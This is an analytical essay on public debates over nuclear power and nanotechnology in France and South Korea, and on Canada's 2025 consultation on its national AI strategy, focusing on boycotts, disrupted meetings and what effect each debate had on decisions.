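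The organisers suspended the forum to rethink it and planned to resume in the autumn, but held no further sessions. Bensaude-Vincent suggests that the government had never really encouraged a debate, for fear of obstructing a promising industry, and that the incident gave it an excuse to stop. If so, the fifteen people who protested that evening may not have ended the national series on their own. As with the British food dialogue, opponents could easily stop the consultation because its sponsor had little wish to continue.

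### NanoRESP, a forum without an open hall

Discussion of nanotechnology continued on a smaller scale. NanoRESP, a stakeholder dialogue forum run by two former managers of Vivagora, first met in December 2013. It grew out of an earlier forum at the CNAM that the health authorities had supported. After Vivagora's public funding collapsed, NanoRESP depended on sponsors such as BASF, Renault and Michelin.

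NanoRESP was run very differently from the national debate. Forty to fifty people met four times a year, and many came back repeatedly, so they could learn from one another instead of performing for an audience. A committee from industry, universities and associations chose the topics, usually a material or a use, such as silver particles in textiles or titanium dioxide in food. The members did not try to agree on recommendations. Twenty meetings between 2013 and 2019 drew 840 participants, and nobody disrupted them.

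The format probably helped, since a small specialist meeting gives protesters little publicity. But Bensaude-Vincent attributes the calm to PMO's fatigue with the subject. The forum also met without many of the critics. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Sciences Citoyennes and France Nature Environnement stayed away, presumably because they distrusted the industrial companies. France Nature Environnement had attended all of the disrupted national debate. NanoRESP had no formal link to government decisions, so the associations gave up little influence over policy by staying away.

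## France since 2005: nuclear debates boycotted, blocked and abandoned

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and the CNDP has organised debates on nuclear projects since 2005. Opponents refused some of these debates both before and after the nanotechnology debate of 2009–2010. Six associations boycotted a debate on a new reactor in 2005, protesters blocked meetings on the Cigéo waste repository in 2013, and some anti-nuclear groups walked out of a debate on a series of reactors in 2023. Their main complaint was much the same each time, that the state had made the decision before the debate or was making it while the debate was still going on.

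### 2005–2006: a classified document and a law on waste

In the autumn of 2005 the CNDP held two nuclear debates at once. One was about the general options for managing the most dangerous radioactive waste. The other was about the EPR, a new type of reactor that EDF wanted to build at Flamanville, on the Normandy coast. Parliament had already endorsed a reactor of this kind in an energy law that July.

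The boycott of the EPR debate began with a dispute over defence secrecy. Réseau Sortir du nucléaire, a federation of anti-nuclear groups, had written a contribution that referred to a classified document on whether the reactor could withstand an airliner crash. The organisers removed the passage, and six associations then refused to attend the meetings. They had been willing to take part until then, so their boycott resembled a walkout.

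The organisers had little legal choice, since publishing classified information is a crime. But four years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, an air crash was one of the first dangers people would ask about, and the public could not check EDF's assurances. Only the state could declassify the document or let independent experts read it, so a better format could not have solved this problem.

The boycott did not stop the EPR project. In January 2006, while the debates were still running, President Jacques Chirac announced a prototype of the generation of reactors to follow the EPR. In May, less than three months after the EPR debate closed, EDF's board decided to build the reactor at Flamanville.

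The waste debate probably did more lasting damage to trust. Participants discussed two ways to manage waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Deep disposal puts it in rock meant to contain it without human help. Long-term storage keeps it at or near the surface, where people can inspect and move it but must also guard it and renew the buildings. According to the CNDP's *Bilan du débat public* (2014), the debate had pointed towards studying permanent surface storage alongside deep disposal. The law of 28 June 2006 chose deep disposal, on condition that it remain reversible for at least a hundred years, and treated storage as temporary.

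The nuclear safety regulator had given Parliament a reason for its choice on 1 February 2006, when it advised that long-term storage could not be a definitive solution and that deep disposal appeared unavoidable. Parliament was entitled to prefer this advice to the outcome of the public debate, but many associations concluded that the debate had made no difference, and some were still angry about it seven years later. The CNDP's president, Christian Leyrit, wrote in 2014 that many citizens felt the same way, far more than the few who blocked meetings.

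### 2013: protesters silence an opponent of Cigéo

The 2006 law also required a public debate before Andra, the waste agency, could apply for a licence to build the repository. This debate, known as the Cigéo debate, opened on 15 May 2013. Many experts and campaigners called it a "débat bidon" (sham debate) because Parliament had settled the principle of deep disposal before ordering a debate on the project.

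The 44 associations that had asked the president to postpone the debate included Greenpeace and Mirabel, a federation of environmental groups in Lorraine. Their request to discuss the future of nuclear power first was reasonable, because the amount and type of waste depend on how long the reactors run and whether France goes on reprocessing spent fuel. The CNDP noted that the repository's area could almost double depending on the waste inventory. But a large amount of waste already existed, and whatever France decided about its reactors, it would have to find a place for about 40,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste and 2,700 of high-level waste.

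After the meeting at Bure on 23 May, protesters blocked a second one at Bar-le-Duc on 17 June. About 150 people silenced a Green politician, the vice-president of the Champagne-Ardenne regional council, while she was explaining why she, like them, opposed Cigéo. The protesters evidently objected to the debate itself more than to anything a speaker might say in it.

The CNDP asked the authorities to take all necessary measures to let the meetings go ahead, but they took no concrete action. The CNDP therefore did not bring back the guards and identity checks that had alienated moderate groups in the nanotechnology debate.

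The survey the CNDP commissioned in the two departments around Bure found that 83% of respondents thought the opponents should take an active part in the debate. This may reflect annoyance with the people who blocked the meetings, a wish to hear a strong case against the repository, or both. The figure does not show how many people supported Cigéo, but it suggests that the protesters had not persuaded their neighbours that the debate was worthless, which fits with the 68% who called it useful.

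Andra then strengthened the opponents' case by awarding contracts while the debate was still running. Leyrit called this "particularly damaging" because it looked as though everything was already decided. Andra could have waited a few months, even though a developer can have practical reasons to order early and a contract does not oblige the state to grant a licence.

### Nine debates on the internet

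In July the CNDP extended the debate by two months, to 15 December. This was partly because of the blockade, which meant it needed time for new formats, and partly to get answers to questions the regulator had raised on 16 May, a week before the Bure meeting.

Local opposition soon stopped one of the new formats, the small meetings that the organisers tried to hold in town halls and secondary schools. These ran normally only when they admitted only elected officials. The school meetings fell through at the last moment, probably because of local pressure. Two regional newspapers printed nine pages on the project in their Sunday editions. The rest of the programme was a series of online debates and a citizens' conference.

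In each of the nine online debates, a representative of Andra faced independent experts on one subject, such as transport, cost or alternatives to deep disposal. The public sent in 400 questions, and the organisers counted 9,337 connections, live or to the recordings. The CNDP wrote that this was far more than the public meetings could have attracted. That may be true, since fourteen halls as full as the one in Bure would have held about 5,600 people. But someone who followed all nine debates was counted nine times. The session on types of waste had 2,610 connections, and the other eight averaged about 840.

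The format had an advantage over village hall meetings because the developer had to answer informed critics at length on a single subject, and nobody could shout either of them down. But it moved the debate away from the people who would live beside the repository. The two departments supplied only 19% of the questions on the debate's website and 25% of the opinions, whereas a meeting in Bure would have drawn mostly local people.

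Participants did discuss whether to build Cigéo at all, and the website received 118 opinions on that subject, more than on any other. In an online session on governance in November, speakers assured the public that the state could still refuse the project or demand more evidence. This was legally correct, but the 2006 law had left opponents with no official alternative that the state could choose instead.

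Leyrit insisted that the debate had taken place and that the people who denied it were the ones who had blocked the meetings. The website had more than 76,000 visits and the organisers received 154 position papers, which partly supports his claim. But the debate failed on cost, which the CNDP itself had required Andra to explain. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, had listed estimates from 13.5 to 36 billion euros and asked the state to settle on a figure before the debate, but the state did not. Benjamin Dessus left the online session on costs for this reason, and he had a good case. Some participants asked for a new debate once the figure was known.

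Leyrit said that organisers often face this difficulty. In an early debate, the public has no detailed studies or costs to discuss, but by the time the studies exist, people feel that no alternative is left. Cigéo had both problems, because parliament had already chosen the solution and Andra still could not say what it would cost.

### Seventeen citizens give a conditional answer

The CNDP chose the seventeen members of the citizens' conference from a list drawn up by the polling firm Ipsos. Nearly half lived in the two departments around Bure. They met over three weekends, beginning on 13 December 2013, two days before the wider debate closed. They spent the first two weekends in training, where they heard speakers from different sides. On 1 February 2014 they questioned 26 people in public, on themes they had chosen. The Dutch panel on modified food, by contrast, had to watch a committee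 question the experts.

The Conférence de citoyens' *Avis du panel de citoyens* (2014), which the members adopted unanimously, neither approved the repository outright nor rejected it. The members were "not hostile" to Cigéo in principle, provided that Andra took the time to test it at full scale and in real conditions, with satisfactory results. Their argument ran as follows:

- The waste exists and somebody has to manage it, whatever happens to nuclear power.
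- It must cool for at least 60 years before anyone can put it deep underground.
- There is consequently no real urgency to decide on Cigéo.
- Andra can use the time for a full-scale experiment, and researchers can use it to look for other solutions.

Supporters of Cigéo had argued that leaving the waste to later generations would be wrong, which made delay look irresponsible. The panel weakened this argument by pointing out that the waste had to cool in storage for decades anyway, and it asked for safer storage immediately. It also thought that talk of "future generations" was misplaced, because its own members were already the second generation to deal with the problem.

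The members gave no opinion on the cost because they lacked the information. They noticed that Andra and an outside consultancy disagreed about whether the rock below Bure held usable geothermal heat. They recommended studies independent of Andra. The disagreement was a legal problem as well as a technical one because the safety rules required a site without exceptional underground resources.

Leyrit was impressed that people with no special expertise could write a sound opinion on so complex a subject, and noted that their opinion was close to the conclusions of the wider debate. This agreement may mean that losing the public meetings did not distort the result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panel and the wider debate probably relied on many of the same experts.

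### Who slowed the repository down?

In May 2014 Andra announced the pilot phase and a later licence application. Parliament passed a law in 2016 that defined reversibility and made the pilot phase compulsory. The panel and the CNDP had asked for much of this, but not all of it:

| Subject | Citizens' panel | CNDP's report | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | No real urgency to decide | The planned timetable was much too tight | Andra applied for its licence in 2023 instead of 2015, and aims to open in 2050 instead of 2025 |
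| Testing | Full-scale tests in real conditions | A pilot phase, and only then a decision on full operation | The 2016 law requires a pilot phase and another act of parliament before full operation |
| Retrieving waste | Possible until the end of operation | Possible for all packages used in the pilot phase | Packages must remain easy to retrieve during the pilot phase |
| Alternatives | Research must continue | Many participants wanted research to continue | Deep disposal remained the chosen solution |
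| Cost | No opinion, for lack of information | The public should have had a figure | The state set a figure of 25 billion euros in 2016 |

The law's approach to testing was closer to the CNDP's version than to the panel's. The panel seems to have wanted the experiment to come before any commitment to Cigéo. Under the law, the state first authorises the repository and Andra then runs the pilot phase in it. By then Andra will have dug the shafts and spent billions of euros, so the project would be much harder to stop.

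The safety authorities probably contributed most to the change. The regulator had questioned the timetable before protesters blocked any meeting. The IRSN, the state's expert institute on radiation and nuclear safety, also thought full-scale tests had to come before industrial operation. Andra could not open the repository without the regulator's approval, so it had to take such objections seriously whether or not the public shared them.

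The objection was more than technical. According to the CNDP, almost everyone in the public debate opposed rushing the project, including its strongest supporters. This made it politically easy for Andra to give way on the timetable, and Andra could justify doing so by citing the panel's unanimous advice.

The blockade had a more indirect effect. Without it, the CNDP would probably have held the ordinary public meetings it had planned instead of a citizens' conference. But the call for more time and more testing would still have reached Andra through the regulator, the IRSN and the written contributions, so the pilot phase would probably still exist, though perhaps in a weaker form. The pilot phase was also not what the protesters wanted, since at Bure they had demanded the power to decide.

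It would also be wrong to attribute the whole delay to the debate. Nobody in 2014 asked for an opening date of 2050, and large engineering projects often slip for reasons unrelated to public opinion.

### Cigéo in 2026

The repository is now close to a licence. The state's public inquiry on Andra's application ran from May to 16 July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires : avis favorable de la commission d'enquête pour Cigéo* (2026) calls the inquiry an indispensable step before the government can authorise the project.

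The five commissioners gave a favourable opinion with two reservations, according to *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026), a trade report copied by the anti-nuclear site nuclear-news. They wanted parliament to supervise the pilot phase more closely, particularly its limits in time and space, and wanted follow-up reviews of reversibility. Twelve years after the citizens' conference, the boundary between the pilot phase and the repository was still not settled.

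The commissioners thought that Andra could use the pilot phase to resolve the uncertainties and gaps that opponents had identified. The pilot phase, a concession made in 2014, has thus become an argument for authorising the project now. A cautious citizen might find that acceptable, since the pilot phase exists to answer such questions. But people who wanted to stop Cigéo have seen the most visible change to follow the 2013 debate help the project advance.

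In March 2026 the state set the cost of Cigéo at 33.36 billion euros in 2025 prices, excluding taxes. That is higher than its 2016 figure, and the cost is clearer than it was in 2013. The commissioners said Cigéo had "undeniable democratic and legal legitimacy". Parliament has voted for it more than once, but local and environmental associations still contest it, and contributions to an inquiry do not measure public opinion.

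### 2022–2023: the Senate votes during the debate

The debate on the EPR2, which EDF developed to succeed the Flamanville reactor, began under better conditions than the debate on Cigéo. President Emmanuel Macron had announced plans for six EPR2s in February 2022, before any public debate on them. But the government planned an energy law for the summer of 2023, so the CNDP could tell people that their views would reach members of parliament before the vote. All the major organisations took part, including opponents of nuclear power.

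The CNDP's *Nouveaux réacteurs nucléaires et projet Penly* records that the organisers prepared by holding 116 interviews and built the debate around ten questions, each with its own public meeting. The debate opened on 27 October 2022. A meeting in Paris on 8 November was about whether France needed a new nuclear programme. Other meetings covered what had gone wrong at Flamanville and the plans for Penly, in Normandy, where EDF wanted to build the first two reactors. For almost three months people disagreed about nuclear power without disputing the value of the debate.

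In January 2023 the Senate, the upper house of parliament, considered a government bill to speed up procedures for nuclear construction. Senators added provisions that belonged in the energy law planned for the summer, including one removing a target to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to 50%. They passed the bill on 24 January, five weeks before the public debate was due to end.

Some of the anti-nuclear organisations left in response to the Senate's vote. They had joined on the understanding that parliament would listen before deciding, and the Senate had not waited. British groups had made much the same complaint about Gordon Brown's remark in 2007, but a vote on a text was harder to qualify than a remark.

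The CNDP wrote that the Senate's vote had broken trust in the usefulness of the debate, though it acknowledged that parliament is free to vote when it likes and that the bill still had to pass the lower house. Its criticism seems fair, because by voting when it did, the Senate removed the main reason people had for taking part.

The organisations might have stayed to influence the lower house, but this probably would not have worked. The Assemblée nationale also passed the bill by a large majority, before the CNDP had published its report on the debate. The energy law that the debate was meant to inform did not come that summer.

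### Two meetings stopped and a change of subject

Protesters stopped the meeting in Lille on 26 January, two days after the Senate vote, and another in Lyon on 2 February. The CNDP, whose meetings they had just broken up, described them as "autonomous" opponents who refused any reasoned argument and wanted to prevent others from debating. This description distinguishes them from the organisations that walked out, which had taken part until the Senate voted. There is no sign that the protesters would have accepted the debate if the Senate had waited.

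On 7 February the CNDP told the debate team to devote the last three weeks to the public's role in decisions about nuclear projects. The organisers dropped the meeting planned for 16 February in Tours and ended the debate with a working seminar in Paris on the 27th.

Supporters of nuclear power complained, with some justification, that the organisers had indulged the protesters. A small number of people had broken up two meetings, and the organisers had responded by dropping the planned agenda and discussing one of the opponents' main grievances. The Lille meeting was meant to cover the cost of the reactors and its effect on consumers, and the Lyon meeting climatic and geopolitical uncertainties. The CNDP's programme lists no replacement for either.

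But the change was smaller than the complaint suggests. The meeting in Tours had been due to discuss how to decide nuclear questions "in the name of and with society", which is nearly the same theme. Most of the other meetings had already taken place, including the one on whether France needed new reactors. The Senate had also helped create the problem that the CNDP now wanted to discuss. If the organisers had carried on as though nothing had happened, they would have had nothing to say to the opponents who had left peacefully.

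The disruption reached only part of the debate. About 4,500 people attended the thematic meetings, and the online platform received about as many contributions. The organisers also held workshops in schools and community centres and sent teams to markets. On the day that protesters stopped the Lyon meeting, one of these teams was in neighbouring Villeurbanne. Conversations at a market stall are hard to block because there is no audience to take over, but they attract less attention from decision-makers than a full hall does.

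The debate also had a weakness that protesters did not cause. The government had not said which energy choices it preferred, for instance how much electricity the country would need. The CNDP concluded that discussion of the "whether" question had therefore stayed very general, with more statements of principle than solid argument.

In both 2014 and 2023 the CNDP concluded that the public would trust such debates only if the authorities took account of them before deciding, but it could not make them do so. After the Senate vote, the CNDP could perhaps have suspended the debate in protest. That would have defended its principles but also silenced the participants who still wanted to talk.

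### The reactors go ahead

In June 2023, four months after the debate closed, EDF applied for permission to build two reactors at Penly. infoNormandie's *Nucléaire : feu vert pour la construction des deux réacteurs EPR2 à Penly* (2026) reports that preparatory work began in July 2024 and now employs more than 1,500 people. The decree authorising the reactors appeared on 8 December 2026, more than two years after that work began.

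EDF's board has yet to make the final investment decision on all six reactors, planned in pairs at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey. It can do so by the end of the year, according to the Élysée's *Annonces importantes pour l'avenir* (2026). The estimated cost has risen since the debate. The original estimate was 51.7 billion euros, according to World Nuclear News' *France launches second phase of EPR2 programme* (2026). LCP's *Stratégique pour le pays*, a report on a parliamentary hearing of 2 December 2026, gives 72.8 billion in 2020 prices, with delivery between 2038 and 2043. The protesters in Lille had stopped the meeting on cost, the subject on which the official figures later proved least reliable. The meeting would probably not have produced a better estimate, but it would have put critics' doubts about the estimate on record.

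Neither the walkout nor the disruption appears to have affected the programme. On 8 December Macron's Nuclear Policy Council launched a second phase of eight reactors. It chose four sites and expects an investment decision in 2030. Réseau Sortir du nucléaire objected in *8 nouveaux réacteurs EPR2* that the announcement came before EDF had committed to the first six.

The council cited the number of sites that had applied to host reactors as evidence that the public accepts nuclear power. This is weak evidence. Local politicians may want the jobs and tax revenue from a power station, and their applications do not show what residents think or whether residents trust the way the state makes these decisions.

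### A narrower role for the CNDP?

The CNDP has survived these conflicts and still organises debates. After the debate on Penly, it held others on the reactors planned at Gravelines and Bugey. The CNDP's *Projet de train « Réunion Express »* announced a debate, open until 26 November 2026, about a railway on the island of Réunion.

The CNDP's remit has come under pressure, however. In late 2024 Michel Barnier's government proposed to exempt industrial projects from compulsory referral to the commission, to speed up investment. Nothing suggests that the blocked nuclear meetings prompted the proposal, and it would not have covered the reactors directly, because nuclear installations are a separate category in the referral rules. But governments that see public debates as a delay have less reason to defend them, and opponents who call the debates a sham give them no reason to.

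Under the rules that applied to the first six reactors, the CNDP would also have to consider holding debates on the next eight. The president's council has again named the sites before any such debate.

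## South Korea: opponents stay in one nuclear deliberation and refuse the next

In 2017 South Korea paused construction of two nuclear reactors while several hundred randomly selected citizens considered whether to finish them. Anti-nuclear groups argued against the reactors throughout the process, but the citizens favored finishing them. Two years later, under the same president, many of the same groups refused to take part in a review of spent fuel policy.

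### Construction stops for three months

Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power. On 19 June he announced that he would cancel six planned reactors and stop extending the lives of old ones (Greenpeace slides, 2018). He left it to "social consensus" whether to finish the Shin-Gori 5 and 6 reactors in the south-eastern city of Ulsan. He had promised voters he would scrap them, but they were nearly 30% complete and had cost about 1.6 trillion won (1.4 billion dollars).

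The state-owned operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), suspended work in July. It expected the three-month pause to cost about 100 billion won, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. Aju Daily reported that President Moon promised to respect whatever an independent committee recommended after the deliberation. Whether to go ahead with the reactors was therefore an open question, as it rarely was in France, where the Senate voted on nuclear policy in the middle of a public debate.

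The pause stopped the operator from pre-empting the decision by spending more on the reactors. But the money already spent remained an argument for finishing them, so opponents would have had an easier case before the first concrete was poured.

### Who deliberated, and who wrote the sourcebook

The committee, chaired by former Supreme Court judge Kim Ji-hyung, ran a deliberative poll. This resembles a citizens' assembly, but participants individually answer a questionnaire before and after deliberating instead of writing joint recommendations.

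A polling firm telephoned 20,006 people. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 5,981 of them were willing to take part. The committee chose 500 from this pool at random, balancing the group by age, sex and opinion on the reactors. Of these, 478 came to an orientation on 16 September and 471 stayed to the end. They studied at home for about a month, then met from 13 to 15 October to question experts from both sides and talk in small groups.

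Both camps helped to inform the participants. Participedia, a database of participation projects, describes a 70-page sourcebook with four chapters. The committee wrote the first two, on the procedure and on nuclear power in general, and each camp wrote one of the other two.

In September the anti-nuclear coalition threatened to withdraw because it objected to the handling of the sourcebook and to researchers from state-funded institutes speaking for the reactors. The Korean nuclear society, 한국원자력학회 (2017), also complained that its opponents had accepted only two of its 19 objections to their chapter and added footnotes on five, which left twelve claims that the society considered false. The complaint suggests that the anti-nuclear groups had real control over their own chapter. By contrast, the German environmental groups of 1993 left partly because they did not trust summaries written by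 the organisers' staff.

### Two majorities

The committee asked about the reactors in three of its four surveys. The second, at the orientation, left the question out.

| Survey | Finish the reactors | Abandon them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by telephone | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Third, 13 October | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, 15 October | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Fourth, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

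*59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (Jung, 2017) reports Kim Ji-hyung as saying that participants had become increasingly convinced and that many in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. But both camps gained as undecided people made up their minds. Among those who had an opinion in the first survey, 57% already wanted to finish the reactors, only slightly less than the 59.5% in the final vote. The opponents lost more because the other side started ahead than because they lost the argument during the deliberation.

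The fourth survey also asked about nuclear power in general. According to Power Magazine, 53.2% favored reducing it, 35.5% favored keeping it at the same level and 9.7% favored increasing it. The two majorities are compatible, since a person can want to finish partly built reactors and still want fewer reactors later. Supporters of nuclear power nevertheless complained that the committee's task had been to decide on two reactors, not energy policy as a whole.

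President Moon accepted the first result within two days and asked those who had supported his promise to halt construction to accept it too, as World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports. Work resumed, and his cabinet also confirmed the cancellation of the six planned reactors, in line with the second result. He had already announced the cancellation in June, so the citizens were backing an existing policy. The Shin-Gori vote is stronger evidence of influence, because Moon followed the citizens' recommendation despite his campaign promise.

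The units, now called Saeul 3 and 4, are due to open in 2027 and 2028, at least seven years later than first planned. The three-month pause caused little of this delay. Stricter earthquake and environmental standards and shorter working hours also contributed.

### What the opponents risked by staying

Some anti-nuclear groups were dissatisfied with the outcome, but many others said they respected it, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). The article itself criticized the short deliberation time and the lack of attention to people living near the plant. A nationwide sample of 471 could include only a few of them.

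By staying in the deliberation, the groups made its result much harder to dispute. Their experts had spoken and their chapter had reached every participant, so they could hardly call the vote uninformed. Supporters of nuclear power could also make the vote sound broader than it was. On the day of the announcement, the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, presented it as support for new reactors in general in *South Korean public gives strong support for construction of new reactors* (2017), although fewer than one participant in ten had asked for more nuclear power.

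Other critics thought the groups had been wrong to contest the reactors through a citizen deliberation. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* argued that an alliance of industry, academics, media and regional interests backed the reactors, and that involving ordinary citizens did not address the imbalance this created.

The groups also gained something. 진 (2026), a professor of public administration, writes in the column *문재인 정부는 지워도, '민의'는 부정하지 말아야 할 공론화* that ordinary polls in South Korea regularly find a majority for expanding nuclear power. The 2017 participants reached the opposite view after a month of study, and 진 still used their answer nine years later as an argument against new reactors. A panel that had heard only from the nuclear industry probably would not have given that answer. On balance, the groups probably did better by staying than they would have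 by leaving, although there is little direct evidence of how they weighed the choice themselves.

### 2019–2021: a review without the critics

South Korea had no permanent place to put its spent fuel. President Moon's government promised to review a policy it had inherited. Environmental groups had also stayed out of the consultation behind that policy.

This time opponents joined at first. Lee Sang-hong of the environmental federation's Gyeongju branch was a member of the preparatory group that met in 2018 to decide how the review should work. In May 2019 the industry ministry appointed a review committee of fifteen people it considered neutral, with no representatives from the anti-nuclear groups or the areas around the plants. A national coalition on high-level waste refused to take part. Lee Sang-hong and Lee Heon-seok of Energy Justice Actions presented their criticisms at the coalition's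 forum in parliament that July, and 고준위 핵폐기물 전국회의's *당면한 ‘고준위 핵폐기물 공론화’ 무엇이 문제이고, 어떻게 풀어가야 하나?* (2019) collects them.

The ministry understandably chose neutral members, since a committee of opponents and supporters might have agreed on nothing. But the groups had helped plan the review and then found they had no say in running it.

The most urgent question was a local one, whether to add storage for spent fuel at the Wolsong plant in Gyeongju, where existing storage was filling up. Without more storage, KHNP would have had to shut down three reactors in March 2022, and the plant supplied 21.9% of the surrounding region's electricity. The nuclear regulator licensed the extra storage in January 2020, before local people deliberated on it.

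In May 2020 a local body began a series of briefings for residents. The journalist Moon reported in *Spent Nuclear Fuel Review Committee "Deep Regret Over Disruption of Storage Facility* that anti-nuclear groups stopped one of them, and that the committee expressed "deep regret" and asked the groups to use lawful means. The organisers cancelled three briefings in all. One resident said they had not spoken for over a month to a neighbour they used to share meals with.

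On 26 June the committee's chair, Jeong Jeong-hwa, resigned. According to Moon's *Jeong Jeonghwa, Chair of the Used Nuclear Fuel Review Committee, Resigns*, he said he had spent a year trying to encourage participation, and took responsibility for a "half-hearted public debate". The ministry regretted this description and carried on. The citizens' group for Wolsong held its orientation the next day, and a professor from the science university KAIST soon took over as chair.

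On 24 July the committee announced that, of 145 Gyeongju residents, 81.4% supported the storage, 11.0% opposed it and 7.6% were unsure. Asia Economy's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* reported that anti-nuclear groups called the process invalid because it had excluded the citizens of neighbouring Ulsan. Their objection was reasonable, since parts of Ulsan are closer to the plant than much of Gyeongju is. In early June residents of Ulsan's northern district had organised their own vote, in which about 50,000 people took part and roughly 95% opposed the storage. However, most of the district's voters did not vote, and opponents had more reason to do so. Neither result is a good measure of what people around the plant thought.

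The government approved the storage in August. On the 21st Gyeongju and KHNP announced an agreement on related regional development, according to Park's *Gyeongju City and KHNP Agree on Regional Development Plan*. The review had lost its chair and several meetings because of the refusal, but this did not delay the storage long enough to force the reactors to close in 2022. The ministry could replace the chair, and it had a strong interest in keeping the reactors running.

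### 2026: both sides refuse

President Lee Jae-myung, from the same party as Moon, has moved towards expanding nuclear power. In June 2026 KHNP chose Yeongdeok, on the east coast, for two large reactors, as World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026) reports. The government's forecasters have sharply raised their estimates of the electricity that chip factories and data centres will need by 2040. On 2 October the climate and energy ministry launched a new deliberation on the role of nuclear power, in which 300 citizens are due to meet from 11 to 13 December.

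The committee decided to ask citizens for an upper and lower limit on nuclear power's share of electricity, not whether they support or oppose nuclear power (김, 2026, *원전 비중 ‘몇 %가 적정?’… 상·하한 범위 시민이 정한다*). Nine experts prepare the material, of whom three favour expansion, three favour reduction and three are neutral. Environmental groups refused to nominate anyone, calling the process a formality to justify more reactors. The committee itself picked the three experts who favour reduction.

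On 23 November the three experts on the other side, who favoured expanding nuclear power, then suspended their participation until the committee agreed to ask about nuclear power's share in 2050 as well as 2040 (송, 2026, *원전 공론화 파행···‘논의 시점’ 갈등에 확대 측 전문가 3명 참여 중단*). One of them, Jeong Yong-hoon of KAIST, had been a press contact for the nuclear society's complaint about the sourcebook in 2017.

Their demand was partly reasonable. The government expects a new reactor to take almost fourteen years, so one begun in January 2027 would open only at the end of 2040. If citizens are asked about 2040, their answer can include few new reactors, whatever they want. But there is no official forecast of demand for 2050, and a percentage without one would be close to a guess. Jeong Beom-jin, another of the three, conceded this in 한겨레21's *원전 공론화 파행… 바늘 허리에 실 매려다, 꼬여버린 시간표* (2026), but blamed the committee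 for having first asked the experts for such figures. The committee offered to ask only about the general direction after 2040, but the experts for reduction opposed that too.

The suspension immediately turned a public debate planned for 25 November into a briefing at which the neutral experts presented both cases. *찬반 갈등에 흔들리는 원전 공론화…시민 숙의에 던져진 과제는?* (옥, 2026) describes many empty seats in a hall for 100 and about 100 viewers online. The speakers avoided answering the audience's questions in order to stay neutral. The committee said it could continue without the three experts because they only conveyed arguments and did not run the procedure. It was right about the procedure, but the briefing suggests that neutral experts are a poor substitute for people who believe what they are arguing.

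On 8 December the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that the three had decided to return (김 (2026), in *[단독] 원전 확대 측 복귀 결정… ‘반쪽’ 공론화 가까스로 정상화*). The citizens should therefore hear from all three camps, although the environmental groups have not chosen the people who will argue for reduction.

### Why the groups stayed only once

| | 2017 | 2019–2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Construction stopped | Wolsong kept running and its storage kept filling | The state chose sites beforehand and renewed two reactors' licences during the process |
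| Promise | The president would follow the result | The ministry kept the final decision | The result is a reference for the electricity plan |
| Materials | Each camp wrote a chapter | Critics had no seat on the committee | Critics could nominate three of nine experts |
| Local people | Few in a national sample | The official process surveyed 145 Gyeongju residents on Wolsong and left out Ulsan | Few in a national sample |
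| Anti-nuclear groups | Stayed | Refused | Refused to nominate experts |

Control over materials does not by itself explain why the groups stayed in one deliberation and refused the next, because they turned down a share of that control in 2026. Poor local representation does not explain it either, because the groups stayed in the Shin-Gori process even though it also neglected people near the plant. However, the exclusion of Ulsan clearly gave opponents of the Wolsong storage a stronger grievance.

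The pause in construction and the promise to follow the result fit the pattern better, since both were present in 2017 and missing from the two processes that the groups refused. The promise means less if the operator keeps building, and the pause means little if ministers intend to resume construction whatever the result.

But the groups may also have stayed in 2017 because they expected to win. The president agreed with them, and a walkout would have made it harder for him to stop the reactors. In 2020 and 2026 the government wanted the storage and the reactors, so the groups had less reason to expect a win. They had also learned in 2017 that they could lose a fair hearing. These three processes are not enough to separate the explanations. A better test would be a case in which a government favours a project but still stops work on it and promises to accept a rejection.

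## Canada 2025–2026: civil society rejects the consultation on AI strategy

In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. More than 160 organisations and individuals refused to take part and announced their own consultation. The official consultation drew over 11,300 respondents, and the rival one received 65 submissions. The Canadian critics faced a broad plan to spread a technology that companies were already selling, whereas South Korea's anti-nuclear groups had been arguing about particular reactors, which a government could pause while citizens deliberated.

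### Thirty days and 26 questions

At a conference in Montreal on 24 September 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, promised a "refreshed" AI strategy by the end of the year, almost two years early, on the grounds that Canada could not wait, according to Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025). The consultation ran from 1 to 31 October. The government called it a "national sprint" and Solomon described it as open to everyone, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada opens consultation on next national AI strategy*.

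For the sprint, Solomon appointed a task force of 26 members, later 28, to consult their networks and write recommendations on eight themes. Anyone else could answer an online survey on the same themes or send comments by email. In *AI Strategy Task Force*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry in charge, wrote that the members came from industry, academia and civil society. Four members dealt with safety and public trust: an engineering dean, the chief AI officer of the Canadian AI company Cohere, the director of a research centre on media and democracy, and a law student.

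ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the ministry's summary of the results, reprints all 26 survey questions. Ten were about adopting AI, commercialising it, and attracting investment, and three were about safety and public trust. One question, borrowing a slogan from Canadian Olympic sport, was "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Another was how Canada could "build public trust in AI technologies while addressing the risks they present".

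These questions partly support the charge of bias. The first assumes that Canada should promote national champions. The second mentions risks but makes trust the goal, whereas a sceptic would first ask whether AI systems deserve it. ISED did not ask whether Canada should speed up adoption at all. It did ask what regulations were needed, and people answered in their own words, so they could reject a question's premise, as many did. ISED recorded warnings about an AI bubble and demands for strict regulation of generative AI.

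### What the ministry did with 64,600 answers

The respondents gave about 64,600 answers, so on average they answered fewer than six of the 26 questions. ISED also received nearly 300 papers and letters that did not follow the questions. It called the consultation the largest public consultation in its history.

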